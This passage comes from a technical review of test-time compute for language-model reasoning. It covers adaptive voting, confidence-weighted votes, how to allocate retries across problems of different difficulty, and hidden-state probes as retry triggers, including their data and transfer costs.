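At larger budgets, a vote over a fixed number of attempts is too weak a baseline. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) test a method that draws one attempt at a time and stops once the answers agree well enough. With Qwen3-0.6B, it matched a 64-attempt vote on two competition benchmarks while using about a third fewer tokens. They then had a coding agent design a controller that decides when to start, continue and drop attempts, based on interim answers checked every 500 tokens. Across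 four models, the controller scored 45.3%, compared with 45.2% for the vote, and used about 70% fewer tokens. Neither method reads hidden states, so a probe has to improve on savings that are possible without one.

Weighting the votes by confidence adds little. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests seven weighting methods in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain vote. The weights almost never changed the answer, and when they did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time. In one 8B model, a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning switched off but a wrong one with it switched on. The weighted votes in *Hidden States as Early Signals* and *Beyond the Trace* did only slightly better than plain voting.

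### Where another attempt is worth making

A program that works on many problems has to divide its compute among them. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) argues that giving more attempts to problems that look harder is often wrong, because some hard problems are beyond the model's ability.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the first k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is

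p(1 − p)^k

This is the value of one more attempt, assuming that the program can recognise a right answer when it gets one:

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 4 attempts | After 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 3.1% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 9.0% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

An extra attempt is most valuable when p is 1/(k + 1). With a small budget, that means a problem the model solves about half the time. Harder problems become the better choice only after the model has made many attempts at everything else.

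Bae tested this on large stored sets of attempts at maths and coding problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. On the hardest sets, the best possible division of attempts solved 5 to 8 percentage points more problems than an equal division. The best published rule that favours hard problems achieved at most 13% of that gain, even when Bae gave it the true success rates. On sets that the models mostly solved, it achieved at least half of the possible gain. The rule therefore works poorly when the budget is small relative to the difficulty of the problems.

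When a test can confirm a right answer, the program can stop working on solved problems and choose which unsolved one to try next. Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems to raise the share that one small model solved from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no policy did better than trying the unsolved problems in turn. Estimates of difficulty from the problem text helped little; on the weakest models, judgments by strong language models changed the result by −0.1 to +1.7 points.

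Bae's analysis covers separate attempts from the beginning, not rewrites inside a trace, so applying it to a probe is an inference. Suppose the error score e reflects only the difficulty of the problem. A fresh attempt is then right with probability 1 − e, and a retry can rescue at most

e(1 − e)

of the cases with that score. This is 25% when e is 0.5 but less than 5% when e is 0.95. A program that retries whenever the score is high would spend most where a retry is least likely to work.

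If the score instead measures whether this particular attempt has gone wrong, a high score can be the best reason to retry. When an attempt has a 95% chance of being wrong and the model solves the problem 60% of the time, a retry has a 57% chance of replacing a wrong answer with a right one. The program therefore needs to estimate both the chance that the current attempt is wrong and the chance that a new one would be right.

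Current probes mostly detect whether a trace is wrong, rather than whether a retry would fix it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports shares and miss rates for each type of failure, which imply that about half of the wrong traces its probe detected were capability gaps, where the model lacks the knowledge or skill to solve the problem. Retrying those would waste nearly all the compute spent on them. A program could retry only when the probe's error score is moderately high, and respond to the highest scores by declining to answer, searching for a document or passing the problem to a stronger model. It could also treat each failed retry as evidence that the model can't solve the problem, and move on to another one.

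A probe can't replace the test in Bae's second experiment. The gain from past results fell by about 40% when the test accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost disappeared at 5%. The hidden-state probes described earlier usually accept far more than 5% of wrong answers.

### Keeping a probe in use

Running the trigger requires access to the model's hidden states, and backtracking also requires control of its cache. This rules out most models available only through a company's API. One way around this is to run the original model's text through an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this to detect unsupported claims, and each pass takes 60 to 198 milliseconds. But the open model receives only the text, so the probe can't detect information that is only in the original model's hidden states.

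Collecting the training data can take more compute than training the probe. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which compares several model families, reports that saving hidden states slowed generation substantially. The local runs took weeks to months and produced about 3 terabytes of data. A single probe needs much less data. Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions to each training problem. With Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school maths, going from 25 problems (1,600 solutions) to 500 (32,000 solutions) raised accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2%, so a small set may be enough to find out whether a probe is worth having.

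Probes and steering vectors have to be rebuilt for each new model, because hidden states are arranged differently in each one. Ant Group trained separate versions of SingProbe for 29 open models. Latent Phase-Shift Rollback also needs new steering vectors for each model, and probably for each kind of task. On 50 coding problems, vectors built from maths solutions improved the score by only 2.1 points, or about one problem. HSRM transferred better between sets of maths problems. After training on grade-school maths alone, it came close to the 7B reward model on olympiad problems, although both often failed to pick a correct solution when one was available.

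The industrial systems that Ant Group names, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Alibaba's Kelp, use hidden states to monitor safety. The studies of reasoning triggers report experiments rather than products, but much of the software for a reasoning trigger already exists. SingProbe also scores how likely an answer is to be wrong or made up. With the larger of Ant Group's two main test models, this score had an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.77 on GSM8K. Ant Group uses this score only for monitoring, and its experiments with intervention deal with unsafe text and medical errors.
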